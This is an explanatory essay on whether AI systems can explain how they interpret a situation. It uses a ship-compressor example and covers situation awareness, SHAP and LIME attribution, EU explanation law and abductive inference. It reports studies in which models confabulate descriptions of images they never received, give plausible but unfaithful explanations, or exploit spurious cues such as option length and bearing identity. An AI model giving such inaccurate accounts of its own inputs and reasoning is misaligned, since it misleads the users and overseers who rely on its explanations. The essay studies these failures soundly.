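# Whether an AI system can explain how it arrives at the meaning of a situation

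## What it is for a machine to interpret a situation

To interpret a situation is to work out from the available evidence what is going on, why, and what it matters for. Doctors do this with scans, and mechanics with engine noise. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now receive the same kinds of evidence and usually return a verdict, such as a diagnosis, an alarm, or an answer. A correct verdict does not show whether the system also worked out what the situation means, or whether it can accurately explain how it did so.

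In an invented case, a ship's compressor fills the air tanks that the crew use to start the main engine. Oil circulating under pressure keeps the compressor's bearings from wearing. One night the oil-pressure alarm sounds. The engineer on watch finds oil on the deck beside the compressor, concludes that there is a leak, and shuts the machine down.

The *situation* here is the compressor with its oil and pipes, the state they are in and how they are connected. The engineer has only some evidence about it, the *observation* that the pressure is low and there is oil on the deck. "There is a leak" is an *interpretation*, a claim about what that evidence means. Shutting the machine down is a *decision*. The engineer might have made the same decision without an interpretation, by following a standing order to stop the compressor whenever the alarm sounds. The decision might also be right even if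 the interpretation is wrong. For example, someone may have spilled the oil while topping up the machine, and the pressure may be low because the pump is failing. Stopping the compressor protects the bearings either way, but an engineer who believes there is a leak will then tighten pipe joints instead of repairing the pump.

### Three levels of situation awareness

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, has a standard description of what comes between evidence and action. *Situation Awareness in Dynamic Human Decision Making* (Endsley, 1994) divides what pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators need to know into three levels. Perception is registering the relevant elements and their condition, such as the reading on the gauge and the oil on the deck. Comprehension is understanding what those elements together mean for one's goals, such as that oil is leaving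 the machine and the bearings are in danger. Projection is knowing what will happen next, at least in the near future, such as that the pressure will keep falling and the bearings will seize if the compressor keeps running. Endsley notes that a novice may perceive as much as an experienced operator and still comprehend far less.

Pew (1994), in *An Introduction to the Concept of Situational Awareness*, reports critics' argument that there is probably no general ability called situation awareness, and that researchers who look for it are looking for good performance. Pew takes a middle position, holding that one must understand a task before defining the awareness it requires. Later measurements give the concept some support. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis, by Endsley herself, with 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

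Accidents give a more direct reason to study comprehension separately. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner and killed everyone aboard. The crew's rule was to warn off a hostile aircraft and fire if it ignored the warning. Based on reports of the accident, Endsley attributes the error to the crew's belief that the aircraft was hostile and finds no fault with the rule. Pew describes a similar failure at Detroit, where a Northwest Airlines crew took off without setting the flaps. They had received an alert for windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and when the aircraft struggled, they mistook the symptoms for windshear and responded to that. With proper handling, the aircraft could have become airborne even with its flaps in the wrong position.

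### A verdict without an interpretation

A machine can respond to a situation without comprehending it. A pressure switch simply stops the compressor whenever the pressure falls below a set limit. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, can do much the same with more inputs. A simple one multiplies the readings for pressure, temperature and vibration by weights derived from past examples, adds the results, and outputs "shut down" if the sum passes a threshold. A leak, a worn pump and a dead sensor could all produce the same sum, and no part of the calculation has to distinguish them because the output is the same for all three.

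Li and Zhao (2026) observe in *S2S-FDD* that conventional models for diagnosing faults in industrial plants return anomaly scores or fault categories, which don't explain why a reading is abnormal or how to repair the fault. Their system splits the work in a way that resembles Endsley's levels. A language model first describes how each sensor's readings depart from normal, and is instructed not to speculate about root causes. Later it compares those descriptions with records of known faults, and it can request data from more sensors before it names a fault. In 2022, the National Academies called for AI systems with models of the whole situation, including its causes. By their account, machine learning at the time mostly handled simple tasks such as categorizing images.

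A category such as "worn bearing" looks more like an interpretation than "shut down" does, but it too can rest on something unrelated to the fault. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, studied classifiers that diagnose bearings from their vibration, and warn that such a model may learn to recognize individual bearings and memorize their labels. They simulated 48 bearings, half of them faulty. Every sample contained three measurements that depended on the fault and 48 that only identified the bearing. No classifier could exceed 90.3 percent accuracy from the fault measurements alone. Yet a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the one above, scored higher than that on bearings from its own training set. On new bearings, a small decision tree, with too little capacity to memorize many bearings, did better than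 the logistic regression once the training set included four or more bearings.

Interpretation matters because a system can reach the right verdict while misreading the situation. The mistake shows only when circumstances change, such as when the crew fit a new bearing.

Ordinary testing often fails to reveal that a model relies on the wrong cues. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing-diagnosis papers from 2025. The 17 that described how they divided their data all used a method that lets the same bearing appear in both training and testing. Most reported accuracy above 98 percent. In earlier experiments by other groups, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to roughly 40 to 60 percent when the test bearings were new, although some of that drop may have come from training on fewer bearings. Machine-learning researchers call this problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed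 to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. According to *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), the effect also arises in models trained without labels, where the usual validation does not detect it and errors may appear only after deployment.

Medical image questions have the same weakness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, gave multiple-choice questions about medical images to 13 configurations of openly available models. Average accuracy was 62.6 percent with the image, question and options, still 54.0 percent without the image, and 29.7 percent with only the options. Part of the advantage came from the length of the options, since the correct one was sometimes conspicuously longer than the rest. When the researchers removed that cue from 306 questions, accuracy dropped by 6.6 points. They conclude that the models may well use the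 images some of the time, but that the score can't be used to tell when.

### Three senses of "meaning"

When the engineer asks what the alarm means, they may be asking *what is actually happening*. "Oil is escaping from the compressor" answers that question. So does "the pressure really is low", though even that goes beyond the evidence, because the engineer has only a gauge reading.

The question can also be *what caused it*. The pressure is low because oil is escaping, and oil is escaping because vibration has loosened a pipe joint. The leak is both a fact about the compressor and the cause of the low pressure, and it has a cause of its own. Someone who asks for "the cause" therefore has to say whether they mean the cause of the low pressure or the cause of the leak.

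Finally, the engineer may be asking *what it matters for*, given someone's goals. In harbor the leak means an afternoon's repair, but in a narrow channel it means that the crew can start the main engine only as often as the air left in the tanks allows. A system with no information about the voyage could identify both the leak and the loose joint and still miss what the captain most needs to know. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) treats this sense as central, describing interpretation of a model's output as relating it to the system's purpose and to the goals, values and preferences of its users. Endsley's comprehension also includes this sense, since she defines significance by the operator's goals.

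A system may be able to describe a cause without being able to identify it. In industrial monitoring, an odd reading may reflect a change in the process, a fault in the instrument, or corruption of the data on the way to the screen. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested a set of fixed statistical detectors on 260 synthetic incidents of these kinds, and the detectors attributed 90 percent of them correctly. Four language models given the same evidence without the detectors' conclusions were correct for between 47 and 59 percent. They did worse with only the raw readings, and two of them attributed nearly every incident to the instrument.

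Klymenko also gave the models the detectors' verdict and asked them only to explain it. This time, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed a set of automatic checks, one of which required the explanation to name the cause that the detectors had chosen. The detectors had chosen the wrong cause in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated it. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do. Still, the experiment separates the ability to find a cause from the ability to explain one already given, which are easy to confuse when a diagnosis is well written.

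### How a language model produces text

Most systems that put an interpretation into words are language models, programs trained to continue a text. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. At every layer, it computes a new list for each token, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. In "the compressor stopped because it was losing oil", the numbers computed at "it" can therefore carry information about the compressor. An *activation* is the list the model computes for one token at one layer.

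After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again.

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. Given the engineer's log, a model might write that low pressure and oil on the deck suggest a leak and that a leak would starve the bearings, and then answer "shut down". The written reasoning can affect the answer because each new token becomes part of the input for the next, but it may not include everything that affects the answer. An interpretation of the compressor's problem could be in the activations, in the chain of thought, in both, or in neither.

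### Faithful, plausible and confabulated accounts

An explanation is *faithful* if it matches the process that produced the output. If the pressure switch on the compressor lights a panel that reads "stopped: pressure below limit", the message is faithful because the switch stops the compressor when the pressure falls below the limit.

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the panel reads "stopped: oil leak" instead. With oil on the deck, the engineer would readily accept this explanation, and it may even be true of the compressor. But it is unfaithful to the switch, which responds to pressure and cannot detect a leak. An explanation can therefore be right about the situation but wrong about how the machine reached its output.

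Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of plausible but unfaithful explanations in *Mirage*. They trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading image-reading models of the time and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, using only patterns in the wording. It also explained its answers, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. Any that appealed to what an X-ray showed could not have been faithful, because the model had never received one.

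A *confabulation* is a fluent statement about an input or an internal state that is false and not meant to deceive. If a monitoring program receives only the compressor's pressure reading but reports that the camera shows oil spreading from the pump, it has confabulated the camera image. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading language models of 2025 about images without attaching them, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. A model can give such a description along with a correct answer. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) lists this combination among the typical reasoning failures of medical models.

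The problem remains even when the model is given the image. *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) tested three frontier models on synthetic clinical photographs, sometimes adding an X-ray. In one example, a model given only the photograph described the pupils as "roughly symmetric". When an X-ray was added, it wrote that the right pupil "appears smaller", which doctors would take as a sign of disease. *Trick-or-Treat* attributes such errors to a tendency to combine diverging evidence into a single account, although two findings in one patient may be unrelated or may point to separate conditions.

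## Explaining a decision and interpreting an observation

Suppose a program takes over monitoring the compressor at night. It reports a leak and shuts the machine down, and the engineer asks why. The engineer may want to know why the program stopped the machine or why the oil pressure was low.

An explanation's *explanandum* is the thing it explains. When someone explains a decision, the explanandum is inside the system, and a good answer mentions the readings, weights and thresholds that led to this output and not another. Interpreting an observation means explaining something in the world, such as what is going on in the compressor that would make the pressure fall and put oil on the deck. A good answer to that question mentions joints, pumps and bearings.

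Each answer also needs its own evidence. The engineer can learn why the program stopped the machine by feeding the program altered readings and watching when its output changes, but has to look at the compressor to learn why the pressure fell. Even a complete record of the program's arithmetic may not show the engineer what caused the pressure drop, and inspecting the pipes won't show how the program reached its decision.

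The two tasks overlap when a system's output is itself an interpretation, such as "there is a leak". This claim about the compressor can be true or false, and the program's account of how it reached the claim can be faithful or unfaithful to its own workings. All four combinations are possible. In each of the cases below, the program reports a leak and gives the oil on the deck as its reason.

| | The program did rely on the oil on the deck | The program reports a leak whenever the pressure is low |
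|---|---|---|
| **Oil is leaking from a joint** | True interpretation, faithful account | True interpretation, unfaithful account |
| **The pump is failing, and someone spilled the oil** | False interpretation, faithful account | False interpretation, unfaithful account |

The hardest error to catch is an unfaithful account of a true interpretation. The engineer finds the leak, sees the oil, and has no reason to doubt the program. The flaw becomes apparent only when the pump fails on another night, with no oil on the deck, and the program again reports a leak.

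A false interpretation does less harm than one might expect if the account of it is faithful. The engineer learns that the whole conclusion rests on the oil, wipes the deck, sees that no more appears, and turns to the pump. False interpretations and unfaithful accounts need separate tests, because neither test would detect the other fault. Counting correct verdicts would expose false interpretations, and editing the oil out of the camera image to see whether the verdict changes would expose unfaithful accounts.

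### Competing definitions

Researchers disagree about which of these activities to call explaining and which to call interpreting. Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "explanation" for a description of the mechanism that led to an output, and "interpretation" for what the output means in context. In Broniatowski's example of a car's check-engine light, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

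In a longer example, a logistic regression puts the chance that a patient with a sore throat has a bacterial infection at 5 to 10 percent and recommends against antibiotics. To explain this result, the system would list the patient's symptoms, the weight it gives each, and the resulting probability. To interpret it, the system would tell the doctor that antibiotics almost certainly won't help, that they could have unpleasant side effects, and that unnecessary use could harm other people.

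Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making. According to the theory, people take in both the exact details of what they see and its gist, and prefer to base decisions on the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. Getting the right gist takes knowledge. In one example from Broniatowski, two classifiers sort cases into two equally common categories. The first is right 52.4 percent of the time and the second 26.7 percent. A novice would rank the second lower. A computer scientist would see that the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, while the second would be right 73.3 percent of the time if someone reversed its answers.

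In the check-engine example, however, neither the explanation nor the interpretation identifies what is wrong with the car. The explanation describes a step in the software, detecting irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is advice to go to the mechanic. The mechanic still has to work out which fault would best explain the readings, a kind of inference called abduction. Broniatowski's "interpretation" is mainly about what an output matters for, and much less about what is happening or what caused it. Broniatowski does mention that a diagnostic code can help tell a real engine fault from an electrical problem in the sensor, but as an analogy for explanation.

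Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, identifies interpretation with *sense-reading*, which is making sense of information one receives, and explanation with *sense-giving*, which is offering an account meant to make something understandable to someone else. An analyst interprets a model's data, workings and outputs, then gives an account to a recipient, who interprets that account and may take a different meaning from it.

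Zhong's framework divides the production of an explanation into modules, with names such as InterpretData and InterpretModel, but Zhong denies that running one is interpreting in the way a person does. The modules extract "candidate evidence", and only separate observation can establish whether anyone finds it meaningful. Each piece of evidence is recorded with its source, the operation that produced it, and its assumptions and limitations, so that a reader can trace a claim back. If only an untraceable machine-written rationale is available, the framework records the matter as unresolved.

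Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) give the recipient an even more central role in *Interpretable to Whom?*. They define an explanation as the information a system provides about the cause of its decision, and an interpretation as the understanding an agent gains from that information. Whether a system is interpretable therefore depends on who is using it and for what. In their loan example, an applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the system too well will game it. Tomsett and colleagues expect that machines may increasingly fill some of the roles they describe, so a machine could also interpret in their sense. But a machine working out what an engine alarm means would not be doing so, because the alarm is not an explanation of a system's decision.

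*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) defines a system as *self-explainable* only if the system it explains is itself. In the paper's example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee at a smart coffee machine and gives up. An app later tells him that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself, so one system is explaining another. Likewise, a program that explains why the compressor lost pressure is explaining another system. It explains itself when it explains how it arrived at "leak", and it could be good at one kind of explanation and bad at the other.

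Leue and colleagues also want to restrict the word "explanation" to provably correct information that measurably helps the recipient to understand. A plausible but false account would then not be an explanation. Tomsett and colleagues' definition contains no such requirement, and Zhong leaves faithfulness to separate tests. The stricter definition suits a coffee machine, because its engineers work from models of what it does and can derive explanations from them. It is much harder to apply to a neural network, which learns its behavior from data without anyone writing down the rules. Leue and colleagues also concede that models of a system's surroundings always involve idealizations, so even a program that could prove how it had calculated something might be unable to prove what was happening in the engine room.

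In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) use terms that conflict directly with Broniatowski's. They call a system "interpretable" if its users can study how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs, which is close to what Broniatowski calls explainable. They call it "comprehensible" if it emits words or other symbols that help users relate the input to the output. In their example, a system names the objects in a picture, and the user realizes that they are often found in a factory and so supplies the interpretation "This is a factory."

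Doran and colleagues see a danger in this division of labor, because people with different background knowledge may build different explanations from the same symbols. They propose systems that do the reasoning themselves by combining the symbols with stored knowledge about how things are related.

Authors still disagree about how to use "interpretability" and "explainability". Zhong finds that some treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability, others hold that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse, and a third group uses the words interchangeably. So a manufacturer that describes a diagnostic system as interpretable may mean that engineers can follow its equations or that doctors can understand its messages. Neither implies that the system has worked out what is wrong with the patient.

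### How attribution works

*Attribution* methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Broniatowski describes them as perhaps the most popular way for practitioners to get technical explanations of a model.

One such method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many altered copies of a single input, such as a photograph, runs the model on each copy, and records the outputs. Then it fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that approximates the model's outputs for inputs close to the original. The weights in that formula are the scores. LIME needs no access to the model's internal workings.

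Broniatowski objects that LIME describes a simpler model in place of the original, and that the two models' results are merely correlated. The simpler model may hold near one input and fail elsewhere. Broniatowski compares this to a mistake before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, when NASA engineers used a model outside its proper range and concluded that foam striking the wing posed no threat.

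Another method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), is based on *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the model's output.

Imagine a program that estimates the risk that the compressor will fail before morning, using its oil pressure and its temperature. It gives the following estimates:

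| Evidence | Estimated risk of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Low pressure only | 0.50 |
| High temperature only | 0.20 |
| Low pressure and high temperature | 0.90 |

Tonight the pressure is low and the temperature is high, so the program outputs a risk of 0.90. The Shapley values for the two readings must add up to 0.80, the increase from 0.10 to 0.90.

How much a reading adds depends on what the program already has. If the pressure comes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.50, an increase of 0.40, and the temperature then adds another 0.40. If the temperature comes first, it adds only 0.10, and the pressure then adds 0.70. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

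- Low pressure: (0.40 + 0.70) / 2 = **0.55**
- High temperature: (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = **0.25**

With more inputs the principle is the same. Let *n* be the number of inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the inputs already there. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With two inputs, that fraction is one half each time, which gives the simple average above.

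Shapley proved that this is the only rule with the following four properties. The scores add up to the total change, as 0.55 and 0.25 add up to 0.80. Inputs that make the same difference in every combination get the same score. An input that never makes a difference gets zero. If two models are added together, the scores for the combined model are the sums of the scores for each. Calculating the scores exactly can take a great deal of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every input, from four with two inputs to more than a million with 20. Software therefore usually estimates the scores from a sample, or uses the model's structure to calculate them faster, as a variant called TreeSHAP does for decision trees.

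The scores also depend on how the software represents "no evidence". Most models can't run with a reading missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a set of reference cases. The estimates above use a healthy compressor with normal pressure and temperature as the reference. Suppose the software instead used compressors from a repair shop, all at normal temperature but half with low pressure. The starting risk would be 0.30, the average of 0.10 and 0.50, and the Shapley values would be 0.275 for pressure and 0.325 for temperature. Temperature would now look more important than pressure, although neither the compressor nor the program had changed. Zhong's framework therefore includes the reference population in what a SHAP-based explanation should record.

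A related problem is that the calculation uses combinations of readings that may almost never appear in the model's training data. A compressor with high temperature and normal pressure may be rare, so the estimate of 0.20 could be little more than a guess. An estimate of 0.60 would make the scores 0.35 for pressure and 0.45 for temperature, without changing the risk of 0.90 for tonight's readings. Zhong cites work on a method called ReCalX that raises this concern about methods that alter the input.

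### What attribution leaves out

Shapley values compress the model's behavior and lose information about how the readings interact. Low pressure alone adds 0.40 to the risk, and high temperature alone adds 0.10. Together they add 0.80, so 0.30 of the increase comes from the combination. The method splits that 0.30 equally between the two readings, giving low pressure a score of 0.55 and high temperature a score of 0.25. A program that always added those amounts, with no interaction, would produce the same scores. Knowing that the danger came from the combination might help an engineer understand the fault, but the scores don't show it.

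Faults that produce the same readings also produce the same scores, as with a classifier's weighted sum. An oil leak through a loose joint and a pump that is wearing out both cause low pressure and high temperature, so the scores are 0.55 and 0.25 for either fault. The scores correctly divide up the program's estimate, but they can't help the engineer choose between tightening a joint and replacing the pump.

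An oil gauge could help distinguish a leak from a failing pump, since the compressor's oil level falls during a leak and stays steady when the pump fails. But adding that reading to the program might not change the explanation. If a leak and a failing pump are equally dangerous, the program may give the same risk whatever the oil level, and the level's Shapley value would be zero. The level would then play no part in explaining the decision, even though it is the most important reading for interpreting the situation. If the program did use the level, only someone who knew how leaks affect it could interpret its high Shapley value as a sign of a leak.

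Attribution can help reveal why a classifier made a mistake, as a well-known example from image recognition shows. A classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies labeled a husky as a wolf. LIME highlighted the snow in the background, so the classifier had apparently responded to the snow, not the animal. Broniatowski notes that a data scientist can use such information to correct a faulty classifier. The flaw resembles that of the bearing classifiers that learned to recognize individual bearings, and it would have been harder to notice if the animal had been a wolf.

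LIME only marked a region of the photograph. A person recognized the region as snow, knew that snow is not part of a wolf, and concluded that the classifier had learned the wrong thing. Broniatowski points out that LIME also doesn't show how well the classifier would do on pictures without snow. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a classifier labeled a text as being about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME highlighted features including the ".edu" in the author's email address and words such as "have" and "there". Again, the scores show what influenced the label, and a reader has to judge whether those features relate to the subject of the text.

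### What the law requires

Legal duties to explain mostly concern decisions. Under the US credit rules that Broniatowski quotes, a lender who turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, since a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not comply. In the European Union, a recital to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions a right to an explanation of a decision and a right to challenge it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

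In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out what the GDPR's binding text requires, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling fits poorly with Broniatowski's terms, because a list of coefficients, which is a typical explanation in the NIST report, is the kind of answer the court considered insufficient.

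The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

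Article 13 of the same act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Tomsett and colleagues use "interpretation" in roughly the same sense, to mean a person making sense of what a machine has produced. A hospital, for example, has to be able to understand the score a system gives a scan. The article does not require the system to work out what the scan means or to describe how it did so.

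Not all of these rules apply yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had come into force a week earlier. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products. The amendment did not change Article 86, so that right formally applies already. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponement also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to systems in that class. It is therefore uncertain how far anyone can use the right before December 2027.

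### Four conditions for an adequate account

A machine that explained how it had arrived at the meaning of a situation would have to do more than any of these laws demands. The definitions above each capture part of what it would take. Combined, they suggest four conditions, which are a synthesis and do not appear together in any of the works discussed here:

1. Some internal state of the system stands for the situation.
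2. The evidence produces that state, and the state drives the output.
3. The account reports that state and the route from the evidence to it.
4. A recipient can understand the account and check it.

The four conditions concern whether the program's account of its interpretation is adequate, not whether the interpretation is correct. A program that mistook spilled oil for a leak, and accurately reported how it did so, could meet all four. The engineer would still have to find out whether there was a leak.

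The program that estimates the risk of failure does not meet the first condition with respect to the leak. It computes a number that stands for the risk, but no part of the program distinguishes a leak from a failing pump. A better program might also take in the oil level and compute one number that rises when there is a leak and another that rises when the pump is failing. The first number would then be a candidate for an internal state that stands for the leak.

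Such a state might still play no part in the decision. The program could compute the number for a leak and then shut the compressor down because of the pressure alone. To find out, an engineer could alter the oil-level reading and see whether the number for a leak changes. The engineer could then change that number directly, leaving the readings as they are, and see whether the program's report changes. Ordinary attribution compares only inputs with outputs, not the states between them.

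The account must also match what happened inside the program. "The oil level fell together with the pressure, which indicates a leak" would be faithful if the program had compared the level with the pressure and therefore raised its number for a leak. Even an accurate list of Shapley values would not meet this condition, because it would leave out the leak. A self-explainable system, in the sense of Leue and colleagues, would give the account itself, but a separate program could also meet the condition by reading the internal state and reporting it.

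An account can be complete and faithful but still useless. A printout of every number the program had computed would contain the state and the route to it, but few engineers could find either. The European court had a similar objection to handing over a formula. Finding out whether people understand an account requires experiments with those people. They can check the account only if it mentions something they can test. If it mentions a falling oil level, the engineer can measure the oil in the compressor to test the claim about the leak, and change the level reading to test the claim about the program.

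## Deriving a meaning by inference to the best explanation

One way for a program to get from a gauge reading and a patch of oil to the claim that a pipe is leaking is *abduction*, inference to the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Hobbs and Kameyama, in *Translation by Abduction*, contrast it with deduction and induction. Suppose that leaks lower the oil pressure. Someone who knows this rule and knows that the compressor has a leak can *deduce* that the pressure is low. Someone who has seen many compressors with both leaks and low pressure can *induce* the rule. The engineer on watch, who knows the rule and sees the low pressure, *abduces* the leak. The engineer may be wrong, since a failing pump would also lower the pressure. Hobbs and Kameyama think that people interpret much of the world this way.

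The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave abduction its logical form. Something surprising happens, it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, reports that Peirce described abduction sometimes as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman emphasized the choice. In what he called *inference to the best explanation*, one accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than any rival does. Peter Lipton later described people as first generating a few candidates and then selecting the best. The survey adopts the same division for language models.

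Logicians define the idea more exactly. Let *KB* be a system's background knowledge, *o* the observation, and *H* the set of hypotheses it may assume. In the definition given by Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a set *E* of hypotheses from *H* explains *o* if

*KB* ∪ *E* ⊨ *o*

which means that *o* follows logically from the background knowledge and the hypotheses together. Most versions also require that *E* not contradict *KB* and that it contain nothing superfluous. Further knowledge can undo an explanation. If the engineer measures the oil in the compressor and finds that none is missing, "leak" contradicts what the engineer now knows and drops out.

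### Weighted abduction

In most of the work described so far, interpreting and explaining are separate acts. *Interpretation as Abduction* (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1988) treats them as a single act. A longer paper with the same title (Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues, 1993) defines the interpretation of a text as "the minimal explanation of why the text would be true". The group built this idea into TACITUS, a language-understanding system at the research institute SRI.

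Hobbs and Kameyama illustrate inference to the best explanation with the sentence "The Tokyo office called." Offices don't make telephone calls, and the sentence doesn't specify which office it is or how it relates to Tokyo. Suppose the program's database contains one office in Tokyo and a man named John who works there. The program tries to prove the sentence from this information. The proof works if "the Tokyo office" is that office, the unstated relation between the two nouns is "in", and the caller is John. The program can't prove that anyone called, so it assumes this, and that assumption is the sentence's new information. The program thus interprets the sentence by finding an explanation of why it would be true.

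A sentence usually has many possible proofs. *Weighted abduction* picks one by giving each a cost:

1. Every observation starts with a cost, which the program pays if it leaves the observation unexplained.
2. The program looks for rules whose conclusion matches the observation and works backward to their conditions, a procedure called backward chaining. Each condition carries a weight. Assuming the condition costs the observation's cost multiplied by that weight.
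3. The program can pay for the assumption, prove it from known facts, or chain backward again to something that would explain it in turn.
4. When the same assumption turns up in two places, the program merges the copies and pays only the lower of the two costs.
5. The proof with the lowest total wins.

The same method can interpret an alarm. Suppose the compressor's monitoring program receives a low pressure reading and a report of oil on the deck, and that leaving either unexplained costs 10. It has four rules, with invented weights:

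| Rule | Weight | Cost of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A leak would cause a low reading | 1.2 | 12 |
| A leak would put oil on the deck | 1.2 | 12 |
| A sensor fault would cause a low reading | 0.8 | 8 |
| A spill would put oil on the deck | 1.0 | 10 |

At first the program has only the low reading. The penalty is 8 for assuming a sensor fault, 10 for leaving the reading unexplained, and 12 for assuming a leak, so the program infers that the sensor is faulty.

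Then the report of oil arrives. Assuming both a sensor fault and a spill has a total cost of 18, and leaving both observations unexplained has a cost of 20. Assuming a leak has a cost of 12 for each observation, but the program merges the two assumptions because they refer to the same leak, and counts the 12 once. It therefore chooses the leak, which has the lowest total cost.

The weights control how readily the program assumes an explanation. With a weight below 1, assuming an explanation carries a lower penalty than leaving the observation unexplained, so the program accepts it. With a weight above 1, the assumption is worth making only if it also explains something else. Assuming a leak carried a higher penalty than leaving one observation unexplained, but a lower penalty than leaving two unexplained.

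The winning proof consists of one assumption, that there is a leak, and two rules that connect it to the evidence. As a claim about the compressor, it explains the low reading and the oil on the deck. It is also a faithful account of the program, because it lists the assumption and rules that the output depends on, so nobody has to write a separate explanation afterward that might differ from the proof.

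But the proof doesn't show why the other hypotheses were rejected. An engineer who asks "Why not a faulty sensor?" also needs that hypothesis's total of 18, and perhaps a reason for the weights. First-generation expert systems had a similar weakness. According to Čyras and colleagues, they could list the rules that had led to a decision, but not the system's goals or its strategy for solving the problem. Printing the whole search is no better, since most of it is dead ends. Čyras and colleagues conclude that working with symbols is hardly enough to make a modern reasoning system explainable.

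### The same case with probabilities

It is hard to know whether a cost of 8 is right, because it doesn't measure anything in the engine room. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman started with a similar scheme but switched to probabilities for this reason, according to *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation* (Norvig and Wilensky, 1990). An engineer can estimate probabilities from records of past breakdowns.

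Suppose that on any night the probability of a leak is 0.01, of a sensor fault 0.03, and of a spill 0.05. A leak and a sensor fault each produce a low reading with probability 0.9. A leak leaves visible oil on the deck with probability 0.8, and a spill with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses by multiplying the prior probability of each by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true.

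With only the low reading:

- Leak: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009
- Sensor fault: 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027

The sensor fault leads by 3 to 1. With both observations, the sensor fault needs a spill to go with it:

- Leak: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0072
- Sensor fault and spill: 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0012

The oil has shifted the odds in favor of a leak by a factor of about 18, making a leak about 6 times as likely as a sensor fault. Oil on the deck has a probability of 0.8 if there is a leak, but only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 if the sensor is at fault, because the oil would then have to come from an unrelated spill. The calculation assumes that faults and spills occur independently, and it ignores other causes and the small chance that a leak coincides with a fault or a spill.

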